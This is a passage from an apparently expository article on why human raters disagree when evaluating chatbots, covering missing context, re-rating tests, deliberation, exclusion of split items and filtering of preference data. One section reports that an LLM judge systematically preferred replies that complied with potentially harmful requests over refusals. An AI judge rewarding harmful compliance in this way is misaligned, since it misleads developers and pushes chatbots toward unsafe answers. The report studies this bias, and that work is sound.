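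Three of the researchers independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check how consistently they assigned causes. When only identical sets of causes counted as a match, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, alpha was 0.68 and 0.62. All four values are below the usual target of 0.8. The samples had at most 150 pairs per dataset, so a share of 20 percent has a margin of error of at least 6 or 7 points. The researchers also inferred the causes from reading each pair, and the raters' actual reasons may differ.

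Prompts that leave out something important are much more common than the splits they cause. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sampled 3,580 questions from five datasets used to test chatbots. Three language models all classified 1,881 of them, or 53 percent, as needing more context. For "Is coffee good for you?", the missing fact might be whether the user has high blood pressure. The models generated an average of nine follow-up questions per prompt, and people who checked a sample found about three quarters of those questions important.

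The formula for two conditions helps explain why so many incomplete prompts produce relatively few splits. The variance between conditions is zero if all raters make the same assumption, because then *p* is 0 or 1. It is also zero if the missing fact doesn't change the rating, because then *m*₁ equals *m*₂. For example, raters with very different users in mind may still find two equally thorough replies about coffee equally good.

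Some splits occur because more than one answer is valid, not because of a missing fact or a conflict. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, raters reviewed their disagreements. They had initially given identical answers on 34 to 82 percent of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and identified cases where both answers were correct at once, the figure was at least 72 percent for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations of the comment, which the raters generally recognized as valid.

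Evaluators can't rely on raters to report a missing fact without prompting. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* describes a dataset in which raters could mark a text as very unclear, but did so in just 3,411 of 211,225 ratings (1.6 percent). For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked five people to judge sentence pairs and rate their own confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.39 on unanimous pairs and still 4.67 on pairs that split three to two. High confidence despite disagreement could mean that raters fill gaps without noticing, though people with firm but different values would also be confident.

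### Agreement for different reasons

Raters can also make different assumptions and still give the same rating. Suppose the chatbot had answered the tipping question with "about 12 percent". Raters who imagine the United States might give it a 3 because 12 percent is a little low there, and raters who imagine Germany might do the same because it is a little high. The variance would then be zero, both within and between conditions, even though the question still doesn't specify a country and the same panel would have split over an answer of "20 percent".

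Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, showed that people sometimes choose the same label for different reasons. They collected at least ten explanations for each of 122 sentence pairs from the raters who had chosen the labels. Hong and colleagues then measured how often this happens in these explanations and those from *VariErr NLI*. They sorted each explanation into one of eight kinds of reasoning, such as relying on background knowledge or noting that the text leaves something out. For items with four raters, they calculated how often two raters gave the same kind of explanation.

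| Vote among four raters | *VariErr NLI* | Jiang and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 76% | 62% |
| 3 to 1 | 60% | 56% |
| 2 to 2 | 56% | 60% |
| 2 to 1 to 1 | 50% | 54% |

In Jiang and colleagues' data, between a quarter and two fifths of the pairs of explanations used different kinds of reasoning even when all four raters chose the same label. Unanimous raters were hardly more alike in their reasoning than raters who had split two to two. The categories of reasoning are broad, so these figures don't directly measure unstated conditions. Raters can give different but compatible reasons, and two who both rely on background knowledge can have opposite facts in mind.

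Riedler and colleagues found that a rater can keep the same label but change the reason for it. Their five raters judged each of 225 statements twice, first against a written caption and later against the photograph it described. The researchers compared explanations on the 170 items where the pattern of disagreement had changed, which gave 850 pairs of explanations. The rater kept the same label in 391 of these pairs, and gave a new reason in 157 of those 391 (40 percent). The rate might be lower on the remaining items, where the pattern of disagreement had not changed.

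Explanations from language models would be cheaper to collect but may not reveal what people assumed. In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) gave models the same instructions as human raters. Groups of models could reproduce the overall spread of human labels, but they also made idiosyncratic judgments and had their own patterns of disagreement. Their explanations were longer than people's and less varied in style. An evaluator looking for unstated conditions should therefore ask human raters for brief reasons and include some unanimous items in the sample.

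## Stating the missing condition and rating again

To find out whether a missing fact split a panel, an evaluator can add the fact to the item and have people rate it again. In one version of the tipping question, the user might add "I'm at a restaurant in Chicago", and in another "I'm at a restaurant in Tokyo", while the chatbot's answer stays the same. If raters split because they didn't know the country, they should agree on each version, with a high score for Chicago and a low one for Tokyo.

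This test works even if raters can't report what they assumed. It also works for other kinds of missing context. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) gives the example of raters who may not consider a comment toxic if they think it responds to another toxic comment. An evaluator could test this by showing them the earlier comment.

### What each outcome implies

Suppose three new panels of 20 people rate the tipping reply, one panel for each version.

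| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country given | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 3.40 | 3.54 |
| Chicago | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 4.90 | 0.09 |
| Tokyo | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 0.13 |

Each version that names a country has a single peak, in a different place, so the missing country explains the split. The means also give an estimate of how many people assumed each country when none was stated. If a share *p* assumed the United States, the mean without a country should be 4.90*p* + 1.15(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to the observed 3.40 gives *p* = 0.6. The variance formula from the previous section then gives 0.24 × 3.75² + 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.13 = 3.48, close to the observed 3.54. This assumes that nobody had a third country in mind and that people who imagine a country rate as they would if told it.

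If both versions stay as divided as the original, the missing country was probably not the main cause. The raters may disagree about values or about where to draw a line, the item may lack some other fact, or the raters may not know the answer. Naming Tokyo gives the item a definite answer, but raters who have never been to Japan might still split on it, so the evaluator should let them look up the custom before drawing conclusions.

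If the variance falls only partway, that suggests the split had several causes, such as the missing country and a disagreement about the reply's length. The added fact can also produce a new split. If the user says only "I'm in the United States", some raters may think of a restaurant and others of a hotel porter, who usually gets a few dollars per bag. The evaluator can then add the type of service and have the reply rated again.

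If the ratings cluster around the same score in both versions, the difference between the conditions doesn't matter for this reply. For example, versions set in Chicago and Boston would both get a 5 if the raters who gave a 1 had imagined neither city.

### Controls

Evaluators usually run this test on items that split the first time, and some of those splits happened by chance. Suppose that on every yes/no item in a dataset, 80 percent of people would say yes. About a quarter of five-person panels will still split three to two, which gives a variance of 0.24. If five new people rate each of those items, unchanged, the average variance will be only 0.128. This drop of almost half is due to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be less extreme when repeated.

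A new panel should therefore also rate the original version, as in the table above. The effect of the added fact is the difference between the new ratings with and without it. Comparing with the first ratings would count the regression as an effect of the fact.

The evaluator should use new raters who have not seen the item and assign them to versions at random. People who rate both versions may guess the purpose of the test or try to be consistent with their first rating. Raters also change their minds without new information. In the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had first called one reply "much better" preferred it again 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 58.6 percent for "slightly better". Splits made up of slight preferences are therefore especially likely to change even when the item stays the same.

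Adding text can also affect ratings, whatever the text says. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found more variance when raters had a whole paragraph to read. Rating a version with an irrelevant detail as long as the missing condition, such as "I'm at a restaurant with a friend", would show how much of the change comes from length alone.

### Judgment Sieve

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested a workflow for measuring two kinds of uncertainty and then choosing a remedy for each item. Each rater marks the lowest and highest scores they would accept, instead of giving a single score. An item's ambiguity score is the average width of these ranges. Its disagreement score is higher when the ranges overlap less.

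If rater *i* accepts scores from *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ on a scale from 0 to 1, the two scores are

ambiguity = average of (*u*ᵢ − *l*ᵢ)

disagreement = −average over *i* of Σⱼ [overlap(*i*, *j*) / (*u*ᵢ − *l*ᵢ) − (*u*ⱼ − *l*ⱼ)]

The fraction is the share of rater *i*'s range that rater *j* also accepts. Wide ranges overlap more by chance, so the formula subtracts the width of *j*'s range, which is roughly the overlap to expect if that range were placed at random. With two raters, the tipping reply could produce these scores:

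| What the two raters assume | Their ranges | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assume the United States | 0.8–1 and 0.8–1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| One assumes the United States, the other Japan | 0.8–1 and 0–0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both notice that the country is missing | 0–1 and 0–1 | 1 | 0 |

The second row shows that ambiguity scores can miss unstated conditions. Chen and Zhang use "ambiguity" for the uncertainty that individual raters feel, and raters who fill a gap without noticing it feel none. Their workflow adds context to items with high ambiguity scores and sends items with high disagreement scores to deliberation, in which raters discuss their reasons. It would therefore send the tipping reply to deliberation, although the item only needs the country to be specified.

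Chen and Zhang tried both remedies on two tasks with 50 items each. In one, raters judged how similar two words are, and the context was an example sentence for each word. In the other, they judged how toxic a Wikipedia discussion comment is, and the context was the comment it replied to. For the deliberation remedy, separate workers rated the items, discussed their differences in an online chat and wrote guidelines to prevent similar disagreements, such as "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic." The researchers added six guidelines to the word similarity instructions and five to the toxicity instructions.

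For each task, 25 people rated items in their original form, 25 others rated them with context, and another 25 rated them with the new guidelines. Each person rated ten items, so each item had about five raters per version. The table shows the changes for the 10% of items that scored highest at first.

| | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity of the most ambiguous items, with context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
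| Disagreement on the most disputed items, with guidelines | −22.2% | −11.2% |

All four falls were statistically significant. But Chen and Zhang chose just five of 50 items for their high first scores, and they didn't have new people rate the originals. Regression to the mean probably explains some of each fall.

The guidelines, the other remedy, provide a partial control. They produced no significant fall in ambiguity on the most ambiguous items, although regression to the mean should have lowered it there too. This suggests that context had some effect of its own. The evidence isn't conclusive, because guidelines can hide the regression by raising ambiguity, as they did significantly on the most disputed word pairs.

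Applying a remedy to every item worked less well. Context lowered average ambiguity in both tasks, but average disagreement rose by 2.06 percent for word similarity and 3.54 percent for toxicity. Neither rise was significant at the 1 percent level that Chen and Zhang set in advance. Applying the guidelines to every item had no significant effect on either score.

Adding context sometimes made an item less clear. For the pair "bank" and "money", the example sentence was about someone sitting on the bank of a river, a meaning the first raters had probably not considered. Chen and Zhang regard this as a real increase in uncertainty that an evaluator would want to know about. Because they chose at random among a word's meanings, the example also shows how much the ratings can depend on which context the evaluator adds.

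Finally, they simulated the whole workflow by using the new ratings only for items in the top tenth on either score. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly. Even a significant fall would have been hard to interpret, because the simulation replaced only the highest scores, and regression to the mean alone would lower the averages even if neither remedy worked. Adding context to every item did not have this advantage, because every item was rated again.

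The measurements are a useful idea, and the results suggest that missing context and unclear instructions need different remedies. There is much weaker evidence for using a rater's range to choose the remedy.

### Context and the ranking of chatbots

Malaviya and colleagues added context to chatbot questions in the form of follow-up questions and answers. For the question about coffee, one follow-up was "Do you have hypertension?" and its answer was "Yes." They compared three arrangements. In the first, neither the chatbots nor the raters saw the context. In the second, only the raters saw it, which is the re-rating test described above. In the third, the chatbots saw it too and wrote new replies.

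For each pair of chatbots in each arrangement, three people rated each of 100 comparisons, for 2,700 ratings in total. Agreement in the table is the average share of raters who chose the most common answer. Wins are the percentages of comparisons each chatbot won by majority vote, and the rest were ties.

| Pair | Measure | No context | Raters only | Raters and chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Agreement | 71% | 75% | 76% |
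| | Wins | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Agreement | 66% | 71% | 75% |
| | Wins | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | Agreement | 71% | 74% | 74% |
| | Wins | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |

Agreement rose in every row, but the only significant increase was for Claude and Llama when the chatbots had the context too. The measure also makes agreement look higher than it is. Three people who each flip a coin between two replies would average 75 percent, and three who choose at random among the two replies and a tie would average 63 percent. The raters therefore did not agree much more than they would have by guessing in any arrangement.

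Even the small gains may not come from the context alone. Raters who were given the context had to check whether each reply satisfied each follow-up answer, while the others gave only an overall preference. A checklist can make people more consistent even when it adds no missing facts. Raters with context also justified their choices less often by style and other surface features, but either the context or the checklist could explain that.

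The winner changed for two of the three pairs, but only when both the raters and the chatbots had the context. People were then judging different replies, so the change could reflect how well each chatbot used the extra information. When only the raters had the context, none of the human rankings changed. The changes are also uncertain because Gemini's original lead over GPT-4o, 40 wins to 33, could easily be luck.

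LLM judges responded more strongly to the context than human raters did. Their agreement rose by 3 to 11 points. Giving the context only to the judges reversed all three rankings, although one of the original leads was only 0.3 points. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that LLM judges systematically check whether a reply meets each stated requirement. So a ranking that changes when an LLM judge gets more context might not change when human raters get it.

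Later studies gave LLM judges information about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a judge score health and financial advice for safety from 1 to 7, first without a user profile and then with profiles written by professionals. The same replies scored about 5 without a profile, about 3 for people in very vulnerable circumstances, and 5 to 6 for the least vulnerable. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used real conversations and health information that the same users had disclosed earlier. With that information, the share of replies rated high-risk was 1.35 to 1.64 times as large.

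Both results show that a score can be stable and still wrong for an important group of users, because a rater without context imagines an average person. Neither shows that context makes human raters agree.

The best recent evidence on disagreement among people is observational. It comes from HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots in which physicians judge whether a reply meets a given criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) used 8,526 cases for which other physicians had recorded what kind of uncertainty the prompt involved. Physicians split on 28.0 percent of cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, 13.4 percent of those with only genuine medical uncertainty, and 13.2 percent of those with neither.

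If stating the missing facts lowered the first group's split rate to 13.2 percent, it would prevent about half of that group's splits. This estimate is optimistic, because nobody added the facts and the incomplete cases may be harder in other ways. Missing information also explained only about 3 percent of the variance in disagreement, so most of the disagreement among these physicians must have other causes.

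### Whether the new item is still the same question

Adding a condition can replace the question people actually ask. Many users will type "How much should I tip?" without naming a country, and a chatbot that answers well when told the country may still guess when it isn't. A test that includes only questions with the condition added would miss that failure.

Kempermann and colleagues tested whether more realistic prompts would close the gap between scores with and without a user profile. They added one, three or five facts about the user to each prompt, choosing either the facts professionals considered most relevant or those ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither set fully closed the gap. Evaluators who give a chatbot a complete profile are therefore testing it under better conditions than it will usually have.

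A related objection is that the evaluator decides which condition to add. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) found that between 16 percent and more than half of the questions in several widely used question-answering tests were underspecified. Language models scored higher when Huang and colleagues rewrote these questions to be complete and kept the existing gold answers. This is good evidence that incomplete questions cause some apparent failures, but Huang and colleagues had to choose whichever condition made the gold answer correct, so they call their result an upper bound.

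If an evaluator added "in the United States" to the tipping example because the majority label is 5, the split would disappear, but the ratings would no longer cover users in Japan. They would show only that the advice is good for Americans, which nobody had disputed. An evaluator can reduce this risk by taking candidate conditions from raters' written reasons and records of real users, and by testing at least two values of each condition, such as the United States and Japan.

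### Deliberation and conformity

Discussion can reveal a missing condition that the evaluator hadn't thought of. Two raters who explain their scores for the tipping reply will probably discover within a minute that they had different countries in mind. But one of them may then give in to the other, and the evaluator may record a single score without noting the missing condition.

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tried to limit this pressure. Crowdworkers decided whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether a sentence expressed a certain relation between a person and a place. Those who disagreed discussed each case in small groups, in two rounds of anonymous text chat. Each person then answered again without seeing the others' new answers, and could choose "irresolvable" instead of either label.

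Groups were less likely to agree when members put the disagreement down to personal taste, an unclear definition or contradictory evidence in the text. They were also less likely to agree when everyone contributed about equally to the chat. Perhaps groups agreed more easily when one member had a decisive argument, or when the quieter members gave up. Continued disagreement could also have caused the equal participation, since people who still disagree have more reason to keep writing.

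The payment scheme may also have encouraged conformity. Workers could earn a bonus for a case only if everyone in the group gave the correct answer, so a lone dissenter had a financial reason to reconsider. The private final answers and the "irresolvable" option are worth copying without the bonus.

Chen and Zhang's approach avoids some of this group pressure, because the people who discussed the items were not the ones who then rated them. It can still shape the guidelines that new raters have to follow, however. For finding unstated conditions, the most useful product of a discussion is a list of facts the participants had assumed, which the evaluator can then test on new raters.

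### When one item should become several

Some questions have a different correct answer under each condition. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the returns of an Indian mutual fund. Over the same three years, the lower-fee version of the fund returned 14.72 percent a year and the higher-fee version returned 13.97 percent. Over five years, a lump-sum investment earned 15.67 percent a year and monthly investments earned 13.66 percent. With one more type of payout, the paper lists five reasonable readings, each with its own correct figure, so a single gold label would mark four correct answers wrong.

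Yadav and colleagues identify fourteen ways in which a financial question can be incomplete. Even with only two possibilities for each, writing out every combination would turn one question into 2¹⁴ = 16,384. They therefore count a condition only if changing it moves the answer by more than a set tolerance. For ratings, an evaluator could count a condition only if the average scores in the re-rating test differ by more than one point.

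By this rule, the tipping question needs separate items for Chicago and Tokyo, where the mean ratings were 4.90 and 1.15. It doesn't need one for every country, because all the places where people don't tip can share an item. American restaurants and taxis can also share one, since 15 to 20 percent is customary in both.

| Item | A good reply | Gold label for "15 to 20 percent" |
|---|---|---|
| The user is at a restaurant in Chicago | Suggests 15 to 20 percent | 5 |
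| The user is at a restaurant in Tokyo | Advises against tipping | 1 |
| The user gives no country | Asks for the country or covers the main possibilities | Needs new ratings |

The third item should stay in the test if real users ask the question that way, but it needs a clearer instruction, such as "Rate how well this reply serves a user who could be in any country." Raters would no longer have to pick a country, and they might agree that "15 to 20 percent" deserves a low score because it is bad advice in many places. If they still split, they probably disagree about how much to penalize a reply that helps only some users, and a more precise instruction could settle that.

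Which of these items matters most depends on whether the chatbot can see the user's location. If it can, the first two resemble real use, and their weights should reflect where users are. If it can't, the third is closer to real use. Either way, the three items together should count as one question in the chatbot's overall score. Otherwise, splitting an incomplete question would give it more weight.

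Splitting an item is only worthwhile if the raters agree on each new item. If the panel for the Chicago version had divided ten to ten, adding the city would not have resolved the disagreement, and the evaluator would still have to decide how to treat that version.

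## Excluding split items

Raters still split on some items after the evaluator has stated every missing fact, and other items come from old datasets whose raters are no longer available. The quickest treatment is to delete these items. Some researchers were removing disputed items from language tests by the early 2000s, and the practice continues. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that judge replies about images, drops a pair of replies if three experts gave three different verdicts or if most of them called it a tie.

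### Why split items make a test less reliable

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman argued in 2009 for excluding split items because such items have no reliable gold label. Another panel of the same kind might have produced the opposite label, so a system that matches it does so only by luck. Scoring on these items therefore adds noise to the result. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman argued that this noise can be large enough to change which system ranks first.

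Suppose a yes/no test has 1,000 items, and the gold labels of 150 are coin flips. Two systems do equally well on the other 850 and give opposite answers on all 150. Each of the 150 moves the gap between their scores by one item in a random direction, so the gap has a standard deviation of √150 = 12.2 items, or 1.2 percentage points. If the systems instead answer the 150 independently, they agree on about half, and those items don't affect the gap. The standard deviation falls to √75 = 8.7 items, or 0.9 points.

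Now suppose one system is better and gets ten more of the clear items right, a lead of one point. If the two systems give opposite answers on the coin-flip items, the worse one will still finish ahead about 18 percent of the time. If they answer independently, that falls to about 11 percent. Running the test again doesn't help, because the coin flips happened when the raters made the labels. A larger test reduces the risk, since with 10,000 items and the same share of coin flips, the standard deviation of the gap between the scores is 0.4 points for systems that give opposite answers.

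Excluding every item that raters split on still leaves some hard items in the test, because raters sometimes agree on a hard item by luck. For the earlier example of two raters who agree on 900 items, up to 125 of them hard, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that chance could account for a gap of up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9 percent of the test. They use a very cautious inequality that holds for any distribution. The usual normal approximation gives about 16 answers, or 1.8 percent, which is still more than the difference between many competing systems.

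Elangovan and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in their chest X-ray data. Gemini 2.5 appeared better than the newer Gemini 3 on X-rays where the five radiologists had split three to two, but Gemini 3 was ahead on the unanimous ones.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chatbots for social conversation, has the most direct evidence that exclusion makes a test more sensitive. Three people judged which reply in each pair was more engaging. The researchers trained reward models on different versions of these ratings and tested each model twice. One test used only the pairs on which all three had agreed. The other also included pairs on which they had disagreed, and used one randomly chosen person's label for each pair. The table shows accuracy for reward models that score one reply at a time.

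| Training data | Tested on one random label per pair | Tested on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels, including conflicting ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training raised accuracy by about 4 points on the unanimous pairs but by at most 1.2 points on the other, noisier test. Reward models that compare two replies directly improved by 5 to 6 points on the unanimous pairs and by about 2 on the others. A developer with only the noisier test could have concluded that training had hardly worked.

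Many splits aren't random, though, so the argument from chance is incomplete when it treats a split item's label as a coin flip. Suppose the 150 items all leave out the user's country. Most raters assume the United States, and so does one system, while the other asks which country the user means. The first system could win on nearly all 150 items and gain 15 points. This is a better reason than chance to remove the items from a test of general ability, because a larger test would not shrink that system's advantage.

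### LLM judges and divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues found such a systematic advantage in tests that use LLM judges. They gave a judge pairs of replies from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with the instructions from a popular chatbot test, and counted how often it picked a winner instead of calling a tie.

| Human raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better reply | 73.1% | 64.6% |
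| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named a winner about as often on diverging pairs as on agreed ones, especially where the human preferences were strong. Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call diverging pairs ties. That standard is debatable for a three-to-one vote, where picking the majority's favorite would please most people.

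A more serious problem is that the judge favored particular kinds of reply. Among diverging pairs in which one reply complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused, the complying reply won 68 percent of the time and lost 18 percent. When both replies refused, those that recommended professional help won 77 percent of the time, while those that plainly stated an inability to comply won 22 percent. On a separate set of underspecified prompts, replies that covered several interpretations scored 8.48 out of 10 on average, while replies that asked for clarification scored 6.94. A developer who chooses a consistent policy, such as always asking when a request is unclear, would lose points even if many users preferred that policy.

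Zhang and colleagues then looked for divisive prompts in WildBench, a chatbot test built from real user requests. They had trained a reward model to predict the full range of scores that people would give a reply. For each prompt, they used the model to estimate how likely people were to give a reply both 1s and 5s, and averaged the estimates across replies from five leading chatbots. They examined the 50 prompts with the highest averages, 5 percent of the test. On 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying reply every time. Another eight were underspecified. A chatbot asked for clarification on six of these, and its reply lost on five.

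The result on refusals is striking, but six clarifying replies are too few to show much. If wins and losses were equally likely, there would be an 11 percent chance of at least five losses in six. The effect on a chatbot's total score is also small. If a tie counts as half a win, a chatbot that lost all 21 comparisons over refusals when it should have tied them would score about one point lower out of 100.

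Zhang and colleagues propose that tests of general ability use only items on which people largely agree. This is reasonable for a test meant to measure skill, but it does not remove the judge's preference for compliance. Their automatic method for identifying divisive items is also too inaccurate to delete items without a human check. On HelpSteer2, their reward model scored a strongly divided pair as more divisive than another pair only 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Conventional reward models did slightly worse than guessing.

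### Hard-case bias in training

Unreliable labels in training data may teach a model to make mistakes on clear items. Random slips do little harm because they are scattered across the data and mostly cancel out. In *Learning with Annotation Noise*, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) argued that hard items can do more harm because they tend to resemble one another. They defined hard-case bias as the share of clear test items that a model gets wrong because of hard items in its training data.

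In their worst case, a classifier learns from 10,000 examples to draw a line between two classes. Of these, 1,500 are hard examples with coin-flip labels, in a band close to the correct line. By chance, one label can outnumber the other in the band by up to about 2 × √1,500 = 77. If fewer than 77 clear examples lie between the correct line and the band, the classifier makes fewer training errors by moving its line past the whole band, but it then misclassifies those clear examples. Since 77 is 0.9 percent of the 8,500 clear examples, a bias of about 1 percent is possible.

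For this type of classifier, the worst case shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the dataset's size. For the voted perceptron, which computational linguists often used at the time, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov found that the bias might not shrink at all, although their proof simplifies how the algorithm learns. They suggested removing hard items from training data as well as from tests, and expected a second rater to expose about half of them.

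*Difficult Cases* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2014) tested the idea on real ratings. Twenty annotators read ten texts and decided whether each new word was related in meaning to an earlier one. A word counted as easy if at least 18 annotators called it unrelated or at least 17 called it related. Of about 2,300 words, 54 percent were easy, 38 percent were hard, with a majority of at least 60 percent, and 8 percent were very hard. The researchers trained a simple classifier on different mixtures of these words, using 80 percent of the words for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this 25 times.

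| Training data | Accuracy on easy words | Accuracy on hard words |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.781 | 0.643 |
| Easy and hard | 0.764 | 0.654 |
| Easy, hard and very hard | 0.761 | 0.650 |
| Hard | 0.620 | 0.626 |
| Easy and a sample of 100 hard | 0.779 | 0.645 |

Adding the hard words lowered accuracy on easy words from 0.781 to 0.764. That is about four words in each test set of roughly 250, but a classifier that labeled every word unrelated would score about 0.74, so the hard words erased nearly half of the trained classifier's advantage over that baseline. Adding them also raised accuracy on other hard words by about a point, and adding a sample of 100 did no measurable harm. The differences are less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest, because the 25 rounds reused the same words.

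This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The classifier had two input features, one of which was a similarity score based on newspaper articles, and its mistakes came partly from rare word senses that those features captured poorly. Current language models can represent far more about a word, so we can infer little about them from the size of the effect.

In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019) found that removing the 4 to 6 percent of training sentences that seemed hardest to label slightly improved models that extract facts from summaries of medical trials. Removing sentences by predicted disagreement between raters worked about as well at first, but performance then fell much faster as more sentences were removed. Difficulty and disagreement were only weakly related in this data, so disagreement was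 a poor guide to which sentences to delete.

### Filtering preference data

Developers now apply filters mostly to the pairs of replies used to train chatbots. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares 13 methods that remove doubtful pairs or reverse their labels. Few recent studies test whether removing pairs that divide human raters improves training.

*CharacterFlywheel* tested whether excluding split pairs from training improves accuracy and found almost no benefit. On unanimous test pairs, models trained only on unanimous pairs were 70.9 percent accurate, and models trained on one random label per pair were 71.0 percent accurate. For reward models that compare replies directly, the figures were 72.9 and 72.5 percent. A developer must collect three ratings per pair to find the unanimous ones, so the same budget would cover three times as many pairs with one rating each. The researchers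 caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement than judgments of what is engaging.

Other studies report larger gains from filters that don't depend on human disagreement. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, ranked pairs by how badly models trained on the other half of the data predicted their labels. They then trained chatbots with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. Keeping the easiest half of one dataset raised win rates on a chatbot test by 9 to 16 percent. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40 percent in another dataset did not help, so wrong labels were probably not the main problem. The best share of data to keep rose from 64 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81 percent for one with 14 billion. A pair that doesn't help a small model can therefore help a larger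 one, which is a reason to filter during training instead of deleting items from the dataset.

Some filters target labels that are probably wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that removing pairs whose labels conflicted with a reward model's scores improved DPO on almost all benchmarks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models to decide whether to keep or reverse each label. People who checked the results agreed with 86 percent of the kept labels and 92 percent of the reversed ones. If most conflicting labels are mistakes, correcting them keeps data that exclusion would discard. But a label may also conflict with a reward model's scores because the rater holds a minority view, and then excluding or reversing the label removes that view.

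*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers what appears to be the strongest recent support for filtering by agreement, though its results are mixed. A language model, Mistral-7B, wrote 54,236 replies, and three copies of another model scored them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. The researchers kept a reply only if its three scores had a variance below 2.5 and were either all at least 7 or all at most 4. Only 1,871 replies (3.45 percent) passed. Training on them raised Mistral's score on a ten-point chatbot test from 7.41 to 7.50. Training without the variance rule lowered it to 7.24. The full method also lowered Mistral's math score by 0.75 and did not improve a stronger Llama model on the chatbot test.

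This is weak evidence for excluding split items. The three scores measure different qualities, so a high variance may only mean that a helpful reply was too long. The figures are also hard to reconcile. Three scores between 7 and 10 can have a variance of at most 2, or 3 with the other common formula, so a limit of 2.5 should remove few replies. But Yao and colleagues report that it cut the number from about 4,297 to 1,871.

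Excluding disputed items can also remove what a model most needs to learn. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) trained models to find arguments with an unstated part. Raters disagreed most about the implicit ones, and majority voting tended to label those as no argument. A model trained on the raters' full range of answers found 71 percent of the implicit cases, while one trained on majority votes found 61 percent. The researchers did not test exclusion itself, but they warn that maximizing agreement would remove the kind of variation in answers that helped.

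### What exclusion removes from a test

Split items are rarely a random sample of a test. Suppose a chatbot test has 800 ordinary items and 200 safety items, and raters split on 10 percent of the ordinary items and 40 percent of the safety items. Excluding the split items leaves 720 ordinary items and 120 safety items, so safety items fall from 20 to 14 percent of the test. The remaining safety items are mostly obvious ones, such as requests for help with a bombing. The test no longer covers cases like the video game about overthrowing the government, where a developer most needs to know what the chatbot does.

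Oesterling and colleagues found that any two of the language models they tested gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20 percent of the samples in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and they expect people to disagree more. But *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) analyzed human ratings in which 87 percent of examples had fully consistent ratings for harmlessness, while 46 percent had raters on opposite sides about overall preference. Most of those prompts probably raised no safety issue, which makes agreement easy. Still, safety isn't always the most disputed subject, so an evaluator should count the safety items a filter would remove before assuming there are many.

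With few raters, a filter also removes clear items. In the earlier example of 1,000 items with five ratings each, removing every item with any dissent would remove 389 clear items and 47 evenly divided ones. With three raters, the same filter would remove about 257 clear items and keep 12 or 13 of the 50 divided ones.

Which items are excluded depends as much on the wording of the rule as on the number of raters. *Multimodal RewardBench* keeps a pair if at least two of three experts prefer the same reply. If half of all experts strongly prefer one reply and half strongly prefer the other, the rule always keeps the pair, because three votes between two replies always produce a majority. But it removes pairs whose replies most experts consider equally good, even though those experts agree.

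A test without split items is usually easier, so its scores will be higher and a poorer measure of performance on contested cases. It may also rank systems differently. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested two families of models on 300 TikTok posts, all removed by the platform, related to a state election in Saxony. People had answered five yes/no questions about each post. Ruiz and colleagues divided the questions, rather than the posts, by whether Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.667.

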